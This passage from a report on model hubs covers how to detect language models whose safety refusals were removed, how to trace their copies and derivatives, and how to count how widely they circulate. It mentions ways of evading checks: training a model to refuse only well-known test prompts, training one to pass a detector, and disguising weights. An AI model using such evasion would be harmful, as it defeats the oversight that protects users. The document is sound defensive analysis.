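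UFinder starts with a graph of 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and 1,309 associated datasets. Each model or dataset is a point, and an arrow runs from it to anything that someone made from it by retraining, merging, compressing or copying. The program turns each point's description, listed origins and configuration details into a list of about 4,000 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A neural network then recalculates the numbers for each point *v* from those of its neighbours *u*:

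h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

Here h(u) is a neighbour's list of numbers, W is a grid of numbers that the network learns in training, and α(v,u) is the weight the network gives that neighbour. The network uses the result to estimate the probability that the model is uncensored. If a redistributor uploads a compressed copy of the stripped Plover with an almost empty card, the card's text is little help, but an arrow from the stripped Plover is strong evidence that the copy is uncensored.

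The network learned from a seed set of labelled examples. These included 1,218 uncensored models, 352 from an online directory and 866 with an "uncensored" tag, and 1,218 models from companies and non-profits whose descriptions mentioned safety training. The seed set also included 89 datasets that contained harmful material or had their refusals removed, and 82 moderated datasets.

Lin and colleagues tested UFinder on a part of the seed set they had held back, and it classified 98.9% of the models correctly. A language model that read only the descriptions got 85% right, and a simpler program that passed labels along the links without using the text got 87%. Combining text and links therefore works much better than using either alone.

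The 98.9% comes from an easy comparison, though. Most of the uncensored examples were openly labelled as uncensored, and the examples they were compared with came from organisations that advertised their safety training. A hub most needs help with models whose producers hide what they did, and the seed set probably contained few of those. Lin and colleagues found 15,732 of their 17,104 models by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW". UFinder was mostly sorting models that a word search had already found, so its results are weak evidence of how many unlabelled ones exist. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that developers can conceal or falsify the information UFinder relies on.

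UFinder identified 11,598 of the models as uncensored. To check the list, Lin and colleagues took 12 models made by each of four methods (training, abliteration, merging and compression) and added some of their base models, for a total of 84. They gave each model 55 harmful prompts and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

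Compressed models make up three-quarters of the list, but only 12 of the 48 sampled models were compressed. Even if 22% of the compressed models were listed by mistake, a random sample of 12 would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. The check therefore can't rule out nearly 2,000 errors.

The list also includes models whose refusals nobody removed. The most downloaded is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release by the French company Mistral AI. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* explains that it has no moderation mechanisms because it is only pretrained, meaning it has learned to continue text but not to behave as an assistant. Four more of the ten most downloaded are pretrained models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2021, before refusal training was routine. Two others are assistant models from Mistral AI, whose *mistralai Mistral 7B Instruct v01* calls the first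 a "quick demonstration" without moderation mechanisms.

Hugging Face made another of the top ten, Zephyr, by retraining Mistral-7B-v0.1. According to the *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, Hugging Face removed the "in-built alignment" from the training data because this made the model more helpful. The card also warns that the model is likely to produce problematic text. Zephyr is a borderline case because Hugging Face deliberately left refusals out of the data but didn't remove any from the model, as Mistral-7B-v0.1 had none.

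Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whatever the reason. That definition is sensible for studying which models criminals use, but it is too broad for enforcing a rule against removing refusals. A hub that deleted every model on their list would delete Mistral's original model, and Hugging Face would also have to delete a model of its own.

### Answers to test prompts

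A hub can check an upload without relying on the uploader's honesty by running the model on harmful test requests and measuring its refusal rate, which is the share it declines. The drop is the base model's refusal rate minus the upload's. If the base model Plover refuses 90 of 100 requests and an altered version refuses 10, the drop is 80 percentage points.

A model can fail to refuse a request without complying with it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. Without the last category, a model that produces gibberish would look like one whose refusals have been removed.

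Detecting a smaller drop in the refusal rate takes more prompts. With 20 prompts, the margin of error on a fall from 90% to 10% is about 19 points either way, which is small enough to detect the drop. On a fall from 90% to 80%, the margin is about 22 points, more than twice the drop. Cao and colleagues used 288 harmful prompts, which would reduce that margin to about 6 points.

A model's measured compliance rate also depends on the prompts and the grading. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 57% of harmful requests, but Cao and colleagues measured only 0.7%. A hub therefore has to test the base model and the upload with the same prompts and grading, instead of comparing the upload with a published score.

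Messenger's grading program looked for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each answer. This method is fast, but it would probably wrongly count as refusals many of the answers in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot that opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. Language models can grade the whole answer, but their reliability varies widely. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared five of them with a human reader. GPT-5 nearly always agreed with the reader about whether a model had complied, while Llama 3.3 70B agreed 68.3% of the time.

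Messenger warns that someone can train a model to refuse well-known test prompts but comply with others. A hub could therefore keep some of its test prompts private and replace them regularly.

A low refusal rate doesn't show that anyone removed a model's refusals. Messenger tested two pretrained Llama models, which complied with 75% and 88% of the requests. Five models that others had stripped of refusals or trained to be uncensored complied with 82% to 100%. Pretrained models score like stripped ones because nobody has taught them to decline, so they continue the text they are given. One of Mistral's official assistant models also complied with 95%.

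Measuring the drop avoids this problem only if the hub compares the model with the right one. In tests by Lin and colleagues, abliterated models answered 68% of harmful prompts, while their base models answered 13%. Compressed models also answered 68%, but the models they were made from answered 72%, because someone had usually removed the refusals before compression. To see the drop in a compressed copy of the stripped Plover, a hub would have to compare it with the original Plover.

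Even a large drop in refusals doesn't prove that someone meant to remove them. Cao and colleagues made 138 variants of eight models by retraining them on harmless data, such as general instructions, programming tasks, maths problems and medical questions. In 84 of the variants, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 84% after training on general instructions or programming tasks, but hardly changed after training on maths or medical questions. A small firm that trained Plover on its own customer-service manual could weaken the model's refusals without realising it.

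A hub that only wants to gate dangerous models can treat a firm that removed refusals through carelessness the same as a producer who removed them deliberately. If the hub wants to punish people for removing refusals, it also needs evidence of intent, and the best source is usually the model's label or model card.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a hub has 2 million models, 12,000 of them stripped. These are realistic round numbers, since Hugging Face counted more than 2 million public models in 2025 and 10a Labs identified 12,360 repositories by March 2026, nearly all of them models. Suppose also that a test catches 95% of stripped models and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

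The test correctly flags 95% of the 12,000 stripped models, or 11,400. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 1,988,000 other models, or 19,880. Only about 36% of the 31,280 flagged models are therefore stripped. If a hub deleted every flagged model, nearly two-thirds of the deletions would be mistakes, even though the test classifies about 99% of all models correctly. Stripped models are so rare that even a small error rate on the other models produces more false flags than correct ones.

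Real tests may do worse. Hurtado's detector, which examines a model's internal activity and altered weights instead of its answers, caught about 90% of stripped models in families it had not been calibrated on, but it also wrongly flagged 11% of the other models. At those rates the hub would have 10,800 correct flags and 218,680 false ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. Hurtado measured the 11% on only 37 models. The rate across a whole hub would probably be lower, because all 37 had been retrained or merged, which makes them harder to tell from stripped models than untouched originals are. Hurtado also found that an owner could train a model to pass the detector, and recommends that flagged models go to human review instead of being rejected.

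### Screening first

The hub can improve these odds by testing only models that already look suspicious. Suppose a search of labels and links picks out 20,000 models, including 10,800 of the 12,000 stripped ones. The same test then flags 10,260 stripped models and only 92 others, so 99% of its flags are right. But the hub misses 1,740 stripped models instead of 600, mostly because the search never picked them out.

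| | Test every model | Test every model, with Hurtado's error rates | Screen first, then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Stripped models flagged | 11,400 | 10,800 | 10,260 |
| Other models flagged | 19,880 | 218,680 | 92 |
| Share of flags that are right | 36% | 5% | 99% |
| Stripped models missed | 600 | 1,200 | 1,740 |
| Review time at 30 minutes per flag | 15,640 hours | 114,740 hours | 5,176 hours |

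The 99% is probably too high, because the innocent models that remain after screening are hard to classify, such as role-play models whose refusals have weakened by accident. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of them instead of 1%, it would produce 2,760 false flags, and 79% of all flags would be right, which is still far better than testing every model.

Screening also saves computing time. Messenger needed two to three minutes on one data-centre chip to run 20 prompts through a model with up to 9 billion weights, and Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least ten minutes. At a combined twelve and a half minutes each, testing 2 million models would occupy one machine for about 48 years, and testing 20,000 would take less than six months. Very large models need many chips at once and would cost much more to test. Lin and colleagues call testing on the larger scale infeasible.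 That is true for a university, but a company of Hugging Face's size could spread the work over a few hundred machines, so the false flags are probably the greater obstacle.

Human review takes more time as the number of flags grows. The figures in the table are based on a reviewer spending half an hour reading the model card, checking the base model and looking through some of the answers. If a full-time reviewer works about 1,700 hours a year, reviewing the flags would take about nine reviewers for a year if the hub tests every model, and three if it screens first. Both figures cover one pass through the existing models and exclude new uploads and appeals. Judging whether an answer about explosives is accurate takes longer and requires a specialist, so a hub would want to reserve that for models that might meet the threshold for a restriction.

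Screening is weak because it depends on producers' labels. If producers stopped using them and the search found only 6,000 of the 12,000 stripped models, the hub would miss more than half. About 98% of its flags would still be right, so the hub would not see the problem in its own statistics.

Testing a random sample of the models that the hub's search passed over would reveal the problem. In a sample of 10,000, the hub would expect to find about 6 stripped models while producers label honestly and about 29 after they stop. Reviewers would also have to check about 100 false flags, which would take one person a little over a week. The 12,000 figure has the same weakness, since 10a Labs relied mainly on word searches and would have missed many unlabelled models.

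Much of the remaining review is repetitive because about two-thirds of the repositories 10a Labs identified are compressed copies of other stripped models. If the hub could match each copy to its original, for instance by comparing their weights, a reviewer could examine the original once and apply the decision to all its copies.

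## Tracing copies and derivatives of a model

A hub that has reviewed the stripped Plover will want to find other repositories that hold the same file, compressed versions of it, or models made from it by retraining or merging. The hub can do this more easily than outside researchers because the weight files are already on its servers. But the more someone has changed a model, the harder it is to recognise.

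### Declared lineage

The base-model label on the model card is the easiest evidence to collect. On Hugging Face, the uploader can also say whether the new model is a retrained version, a quantized copy, a merge or an adapter (a small file of changes to load on top of the base). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these labels to map families of models from data on 1.86 million repositories. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 declared derivatives over several generations. Developers had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, and only two of those 18 had derivatives of their own. A hub could use the same labels to trace the declared derivatives of the stripped Plover.

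However, nobody verifies the label, and many uploaders leave it blank. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no model card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. Many of the other cards named only the earliest ancestor. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that at most about one model in five named its direct parent.

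Listing only the original model as the base is a particular problem with stripped models. If a redistributor compresses the stripped Plover and names the original Plover as the base, the copy appears on the family tree beside the stripped model instead of below it, among Plover's harmless derivatives.

A hub can recover some missing links between derived models and their base models from the text of the derived models' cards. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derived models whose cards had lost their structured labels. A simple program that picked out model names in the remaining text found the right base model in 54.3% of cases. The test could include only models with a known base, so their cards were probably better than average.

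Configuration files can also help fill in missing metadata. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of derivation were empty. They trained a program to fill these in from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. With the program's predictions, they could follow the method from one model to the next in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. The program could help a hub separate quantized copies from retrained models among known relatives, but it would not find unknown relatives, because it predicts how someone made a model, not which model they started from.

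Some uploaders also misreport a model's origin. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites Llama3-V, a 2024 model that turned out to be largely a copy of another project's work. Hugging Face's own data often missed which models were derived from which, so for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues paid trained annotators to record the derivations of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. A hub can afford to pay annotators for its most popular models, but not for all 3 million.

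### File hashes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is always 256 bits long, however large the file. A hub can use hashes to find copies in three steps:

1. It calculates the hash of each file in the stripped Plover's repository and stores it in an index.
2. It calculates the hash of every other file on the site, and of each new file as it arrives.
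3. It looks up each hash in the index. A match means that the two files are identical.

Identical files always have the same hash, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. A matching hash therefore identifies a copy even if someone has changed the file's name, the account and the model card. The hub needs access to the whole file, but it does not need to test the method on a sample of models to establish its accuracy. Hashing also adds very little work, since the hub already has to read each file once to store it. One hash for each of 3 million models would take up less than 100 megabytes.

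Changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't be used to measure how similar two files are. Quantizing Plover rounds nearly every weight, so the quantized version's hash doesn't match the full version's. The hashes of retrained and merged versions don't match it either. Editing a word in the header that describes a weight file's contents, or dividing the same weights among a different number of files, also changes the hashes, even though the model stays the same.

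The hub could hash each layer's weights separately to match copies whose file headers have changed or whose weights have been divided into files differently. This would also match any layers that an edit had left untouched, but it would still miss quantized copies. Once a reviewer has linked one redistributor's quantized Plover to the stripped model, though, the hub can use that file's hash to find every account that has uploaded it again. Hubs can also exchange hashes.

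### Comparing weights

To recognise a copy whose numbers have changed slightly, a hub can measure how closely the weights of two models agree. It lines up the matching layers of models A and B and treats the weights in each layer as a long list of numbers. For layer *l*, with weights a₁, a₂, … in one model and b₁, b₂, … in the other, the similarity is:

s(l) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists are the same or differ only in scale, and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Averaging it over all L layers gives a score for the two models:

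S(A, B) = (1/L) × Σ s(l)

Suppose a layer has only four weights, and compression rounds each one to the nearest half.

| Model | Weights in the layer | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, −0.4, 0.1, −0.7 | 1.00 |
| Quantized copy | 1.0, −0.5, 0.0, −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated model | 0.3, 0.8, −0.5, −0.2 | 0.01 |

For the quantized copy, the products of the paired weights are 0.80, 0.20, 0 and 0.35, which add up to 1.35. Dividing by √1.30 × √1.50, or about 1.40, gives 0.97. For the unrelated model, the products are 0.24, −0.32, −0.05 and 0.14, which add up to only 0.01. Two unrelated lists of four numbers could easily agree by chance, but unrelated layers with millions of weights hardly ever do. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a four-bit copy of Mistral 7B with its original and got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

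The tool modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, and compares the samples using cosine similarity and three other measures. This takes about two minutes per model on an ordinary processor. In a test on 15 real models, it picked the right parent from eight candidates for 13 of them. The other two were of types it does not yet fully support. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families, which is encouraging, but with so few comparisons the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 3%.

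A large hub could manage the computing time and storage. At two minutes each, sampling all 3 million models on Hugging Face would take one machine about 11 years, or a hundred machines about six weeks. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 1,145,805 public models that users had created in 2025, or about 3,100 a day. Five machines could keep up with new uploads at that rate. The samples would fill about 4.5 terabytes. These estimates are probably too high, because many models are smaller than Mistral 7B and the hub would read them from its own disks.

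A similarity score means little without knowing how unrelated models score on the same measure. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a similarity of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how the spread of the weights varied from layer to layer. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure, so 0.927 was unusual, but much less striking than it would be if unrelated models scored zero. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

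Models that different developers train separately can also share some structure. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) subtract this shared structure before comparing two models, and count the models as related only if they score higher than any pair known to be independent. In 45 comparisons of small language models, with about 30 million weights each, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Among ten public models with the same design as Llama 2, the method correctly identified the three that were related to it and the seven that were not. It still worked when the researchers disguised the weights without altering the models' behaviour. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that such disguises defeat most of modelDNA's measures.

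Heavy retraining also weakens the evidence that one model derives from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based measures fell clearly on some extensively retrained models. The score from its own method, which compares the computations inside running models, stayed close to 1. However, a hub would have to run every model to use this method.

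Tracing a model is harder when its architecture has been changed, because its layers no longer match the original's one to one. SOLAR-10.7B was made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA found no match between the two. Thakur and Khoury's method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same layer width. Failing to find a match therefore doesn't prove that two models are unrelated.

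Comparing weights cannot link a distilled model to the original, because a distilled model is trained from scratch to imitate the original's answers. It may behave much like the original, but none of its weights come from that model.

Merging combines the weights of several models, which usually share the same base model. If a merge is 60% model A and 40% model B, each of its weights is roughly 0.6 times A's plus 0.4 times B's. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate these shares by calculating which ones best reproduce the merged weights. The creator of one merge, Monarch-7B, had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the calculation gave 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The method requires a list of possible parents, and when the list omitted a model's true parent, the calculation assigned shares to more distant ancestors instead.

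### Inferring a family tree

Similarity scores show that models are related, but not which came first. Horwitz and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct a family tree from the models' weights. They first measure the distance between each pair of models, defined as the average size of the difference between their matching layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance correlated almost perfectly with the number of steps between two models. They then group models that are close together, which separates one family from another.

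Within a family, they estimate the direction of descent from kurtosis, a measure of how many weights lie far from the average:

k = Σ over layers of E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w stands for the weights in a layer, μ for their average, and E for the mean over the layer. Extreme weights become more common during a model's initial training and less common when someone retrains it for a narrower task, so the model with the higher value is probably the parent. A standard algorithm finds the set of parent-to-child links with the lowest total distance, penalizing links that contradict this order.

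Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on more than 500 models. It placed 83% to 100% of models correctly in the four main sets, depending on how the researchers had retrained them, and 79% in a deeper tree of 121 models. Compressing half of the models to 16 or 8 bits per weight reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the researchers did not test four-bit compression, and nearly all of the models were image classifiers, most with about 86 million weights, roughly a hundredth of Plover's size. The rule for deciding which of two models is the parent may fail for abliterated models, because it depends on how training changes the weights, and abliteration edits them without training. Upload dates would often be a simpler way to identify the parent.

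Building a complete tree takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing one layer from each of 10,000 small models took about five minutes on an ordinary processor. Three million models form 90,000 times as many pairs, so comparing them at the same speed would take more than ten months, not counting the time to load the models. Casper and colleagues consider tracing across a whole hub intractable with current methods and infrastructure. But a hub looking only for relatives of 12,000 known stripped models needs less than 1% of those comparisons, and it can skip any pair whose layers differ in shape.

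### Comparing outputs

A hub can also test a model's ancestry by comparing its output with that of other models. This helps when someone offers a model only as an online service and keeps the weights private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the model and its suspected parent the same random prompts and counts how often both choose the same next token (a word or part of a word). The test repeats this count with a set of control models that are not ancestors of the tested model. If the tested model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control, the test classifies it as a descendant.

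For example, suppose an upload agrees with Plover on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410. The gap of 21 percentage points is nearly ten times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If the closest control agreed on 600, the gap would be smaller than one standard error, and the test would provide no evidence of descent.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 prompts per model, they identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the parents they named were correct. They got similar accuracy with only 500 carefully selected prompts. With more prompts, they found more descendants but also got more false matches, because the test began to detect similarities unrelated to ancestry. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls, the share of correct matches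 fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other.

To test a model by its outputs, the hub has to run it. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, five times as long as modelDNA takes, so a hub would reserve output tests for cases where it can't compare weights. Close relatives are also hard to tell apart. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) sets a stricter test with 34 models, in which only a model's direct parent, not a sibling, counts as correct. A hub trying to distinguish the original Plover from the stripped version faces the same problem, because the two will answer most ordinary prompts alike.

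Another approach identifies a model's family by the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this on 76 derivatives of seven base models. The pattern was much weaker in distilled models and in pruned ones, which have had some of their weights deleted. The approach probably also works poorly on models whose refusals have been removed, since the removal disrupts the activity it measures.

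### Fingerprints and watermarks from developers

A developer can make copies and derivatives of a model easier to trace by marking the model before release. One kind of mark, a fingerprint, is a secret prompt that the developer trains the model to answer in an unusual way. Another, a watermark, is a faint numerical pattern in the weights. To check for a fingerprint, the hub needs the secret prompt and has to run the model, but a few answers are enough. To check for a watermark, it needs the model file and the developer's key.

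Marks vary in how well they survive changes to the model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived compression and that most survived retraining on general instructions and medical conversations. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging a marked Llama 2 model with a mathematics model quickly erased two earlier kinds of fingerprint, while its own remained detectable nearly 100% of the time. Both results come from developers testing their own fingerprints. Casper and colleagues warn that compression, retraining, merging and pruning can make current watermarks undetectable, and that even the sturdier ones are vulnerable to distillation.

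The larger obstacle is that developers would have to adopt these marks. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded language model families of 2025. Some developers may use marks without disclosing them, but a hub can't look for a mark it doesn't know about. Marking new models also wouldn't help hubs trace the millions of models already online.

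### Relatives that still refuse

A model's ancestry does not prove that anyone removed its refusals. Plover's harmless derivatives would inherit a mark in the original just as the stripped version would, and comparing weights would link all of them. Light retraining changes the weights very little. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, Nous-Hermes, a retrained Llama 2 model, had a similarity score of 0.9998 with its base, closer than the four-bit copy of Mistral was to its original. A hub that restricted every model resembling a stripped one would restrict whole families. The Mistral 7B family in the atlas by Horwitz and colleagues has about 17,500 members.

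The hub therefore has to work out whether a compressed Plover came from the original or from the stripped version. A plain similarity score may not settle this, since Bin Adil and Aamir found that rounding to four bits changes the weights about as much as light retraining does. But the hub has both full-precision models, so it could adapt the calculation for merges, with x₀ for the weights of the original, x₁ for those of the stripped version and y for those of the copy:

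y − x₀ ≈ α(x₁ − x₀)

If α is close to 1, the copy contains the producer's edit, and if it is close to 0, the copy came from the original. Rounding errors should mostly cancel out over millions of weights. Bin Adil and Aamir tried their calculation on merges, not on stripped models, so a hub would first have to test this version on copies of known origin.

Matched models need different amounts of further checking, depending on how they are related to the stripped model. Staff don't need to test an exact copy again, although its uploader may have a different purpose or have taken better precautions. A quantized copy that contains the edit needs only a short behaviour test. Staff need to run the full comparison of refusal rates on a model retrained from the stripped Plover, because it may have learned to refuse again. They also need to run it on a model that is 40% stripped Plover, which may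 refuse some requests and answer others.

The table shows which relatives of a known model each method can find, whether or not they still refuse.

| Method | Exact copy | Quantized copy | Retrained model | Merge | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared lineage | If the uploader reports it | If the uploader reports it | If the uploader reports it | If the uploader reports it | If the uploader reports it |
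| File hash | Yes | No, except re-uploads of a known compressed file | No | No | No |
| Weight comparison | Yes | Yes | Usually, but less reliable after heavy retraining | Yes, with a list of possible parents | No |
| Inferred family tree | Yes | Yes at 8 bits, untested at 4 | Usually | Promising in one small experiment | No |
| Output comparison | Yes | Probably | 80–90% found | Uncertain | Possibly, but a match would not show shared weights |
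| Developer's fingerprint or watermark | Yes, if the developer added one | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Unreliable |

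## Counting how widely modified models circulate

Published counts of models on Hugging Face whose refusals have been removed range from about 6,000 to more than 15,000. Much of the difference comes from what people count. One edit to a model's weights can appear in a dozen repositories, and thousands of people may download one repository while nobody downloads another. A hub that can link copies to their originals could report edits, repositories and downloaders separately, but outsiders see only the repositories and a rough download figure.

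### The 10a Labs survey

The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs, which used GPT-5 to sort its search results. This left 12,360 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026: 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing refusals or training harmful behaviour.

That is an average of about 2.4 compressed copies per original, but the number varies widely. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9.

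Producers and redistributors are mostly different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistribute. Most producers (61%) published a single model, while three redistributors published 52% of all the compressed copies. The largest redistributor, which published 36% of the copies, takes requests from users on a public page that has about 3,000 discussions. The third-largest has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of them stripped, so it probably doesn't single out stripped models. It also describes itself as part of the largest redistributor's team, so the two may be one operation.

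A tool that automates abliteration appeared in November 2025. Producers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. About half of the tool's users published more than one model, compared with 25–31% of people who retrained models instead.

The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month. Producers made the other 155 or so a month in other ways or didn't name the tool. The increase may also be overstated, because 10a Labs could count only repositories that still existed when it searched. Any that disappeared earlier are missing from the 2024 and 2025 totals.

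Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against a human reader's, and 10a Labs did not measure how many models with their refusals removed its search missed. If 5% of the repositories GPT-5 accepted were mistakes, the total would include about 600 that do not belong. The survey also covered only public repositories on one hub.

### Applications that use stripped models

10a Labs then looked for software that uses these models. From 44,705 candidate repositories on GitHub, it identified 1,643 applications that include a stripped model, recommend one or use one by default. General chatbots make up 37% of these applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

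The 25% depends on a broad definition of "malicious". It covers programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also those whose content "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe an erotic story generator. Lin and colleagues had two security specialists manually review GitHub projects. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models and classed most as benign and only 14, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 were for explicit role-play or storytelling. The closest to extremism was a program that imitated Hitler, using a small model its developer had retrained on Hitler's speeches, books and letters.

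The growth in applications did not follow the growth in models. Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the increase began months before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs links the increase to Ollama, which lets people install a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. One family of stripped models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Models from the producer with 1,800 copies on Hugging Face are used in only about 7%. Developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install, so the number of versions on a hub is a poor guide to which ones people use.

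### Why the totals differ

| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Language models without proper safeguards, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories of text-generating models that match any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories for deliberate refusal removal, including copies and datasets | 12,360 |
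| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |
| An enthusiasts' online catalogue | Late 2026 | Abliterated, retrained and repackaged models | Over 15,000 |

Lin and colleagues found nearly as many models in July 2025 as 10a Labs found eight months later, after production had surged. But their list goes back to March 2022 and includes models that never had refusals, while 10a Labs counted models from 2024 onward and tried to include only those whose refusals were deliberately removed. The total in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* may be too high or too low, because its vaguer search terms bring in models whose refusals nobody removed, and the search misses modified models whose names and descriptions don't mention the change.

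The word "abliterated" is also confusing. Lin and colleagues counted only 548 abliterated models because they classified each model by its most recent modification. They filed a compressed copy of an abliterated model under compression, which accounted for 8,647 of the models in their total.

WYSU's figure of more than 6,000 for May 2026 probably includes many copies. If producers had kept up the pace that 10a Labs measured, they would have made only about 4,200 originals by then, using all methods combined. The tenfold rise from WYSU's figure of about 600 for 2024 is therefore a rise in listings, and the number of separate edits may have grown more slowly.

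Suppose the producer of the stripped Plover publishes it in one repository, and three redistributors each publish a repository containing eight compressed versions. The hub then holds one edit, four repositories and 25 versions of the weights. A moderator planning reviews needs the number of edits, while someone estimating how many pages a decision would affect needs the number of repositories.

By the same reasoning, the 12,360 repositories contain at most about 4,000 separately made models (3,471 originals and 547 merges). There could be fewer, because 10a Labs counted repositories without checking whether any held the same weights. Hugging Face could check by comparing file hashes.

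### What a download count measures

Downloads come closer to measuring use, but the public counter records file requests rather than people. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of how widely people use open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) warn that bots and automated software tests inflate the figures, particularly for small models. A test that fetched the stripped Plover's configuration file every hour would add about 720 downloads a month. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that someone who rents a new cloud machine each day may have to download the model each time.

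Download counts can also be too low, because a company can download a model once, store it, and serve any number of customers. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that offered two uncensored models under new names. The operator could have served all those users from one download of each model.

All-time download totals can even fall. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, reports that the total for one Qwen model dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days in June. The total for a DeepSeek model fell 10% over the same period. Someone replying on behalf of the company's team called this a known issue but gave no cause. Calculating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next would have produced a negative number.

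Lambert and Brand still found that downloads showed the same broad trends as other evidence of use, such as the amount of text that models generate through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. But they studied about 1,500 leading models with about 2 billion downloads in total. Errors matter much more for a repository with 200 downloads, since one test that downloads the model every hour would add that many in nine days.

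### How a few repositories dominate

The 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* together had 43.1 million downloads by September 2025, not counting 837 repositories for which no figure was available. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Five of the 1,303 accounts received 60.6% of these downloads, and 20 received 85.8%. The paper's abstract instead reports that the top 5% of accounts received about 60%. That must be a mistake, because 5% would be 65 accounts, and the top 20 alone received far more than 60%.

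About half of all repositories on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each. If the same is true of these repositories, the 4,304 least downloaded had fewer than 861,000 downloads combined, or 2% of the total. If Hugging Face deleted them, it would halve the number of stripped models, but the remaining repositories would still account for 98% of past downloads.

Averages are also misleading. The models that Lin and colleagues identified averaged 15,461 downloads each, but only about 8% had more than 10,000. The average implies a total of about 179 million downloads, of which 79 million were of eight original releases with their refusals intact. A download total for "uncensored" models could therefore come largely from models that no rule on refusal removal would cover.

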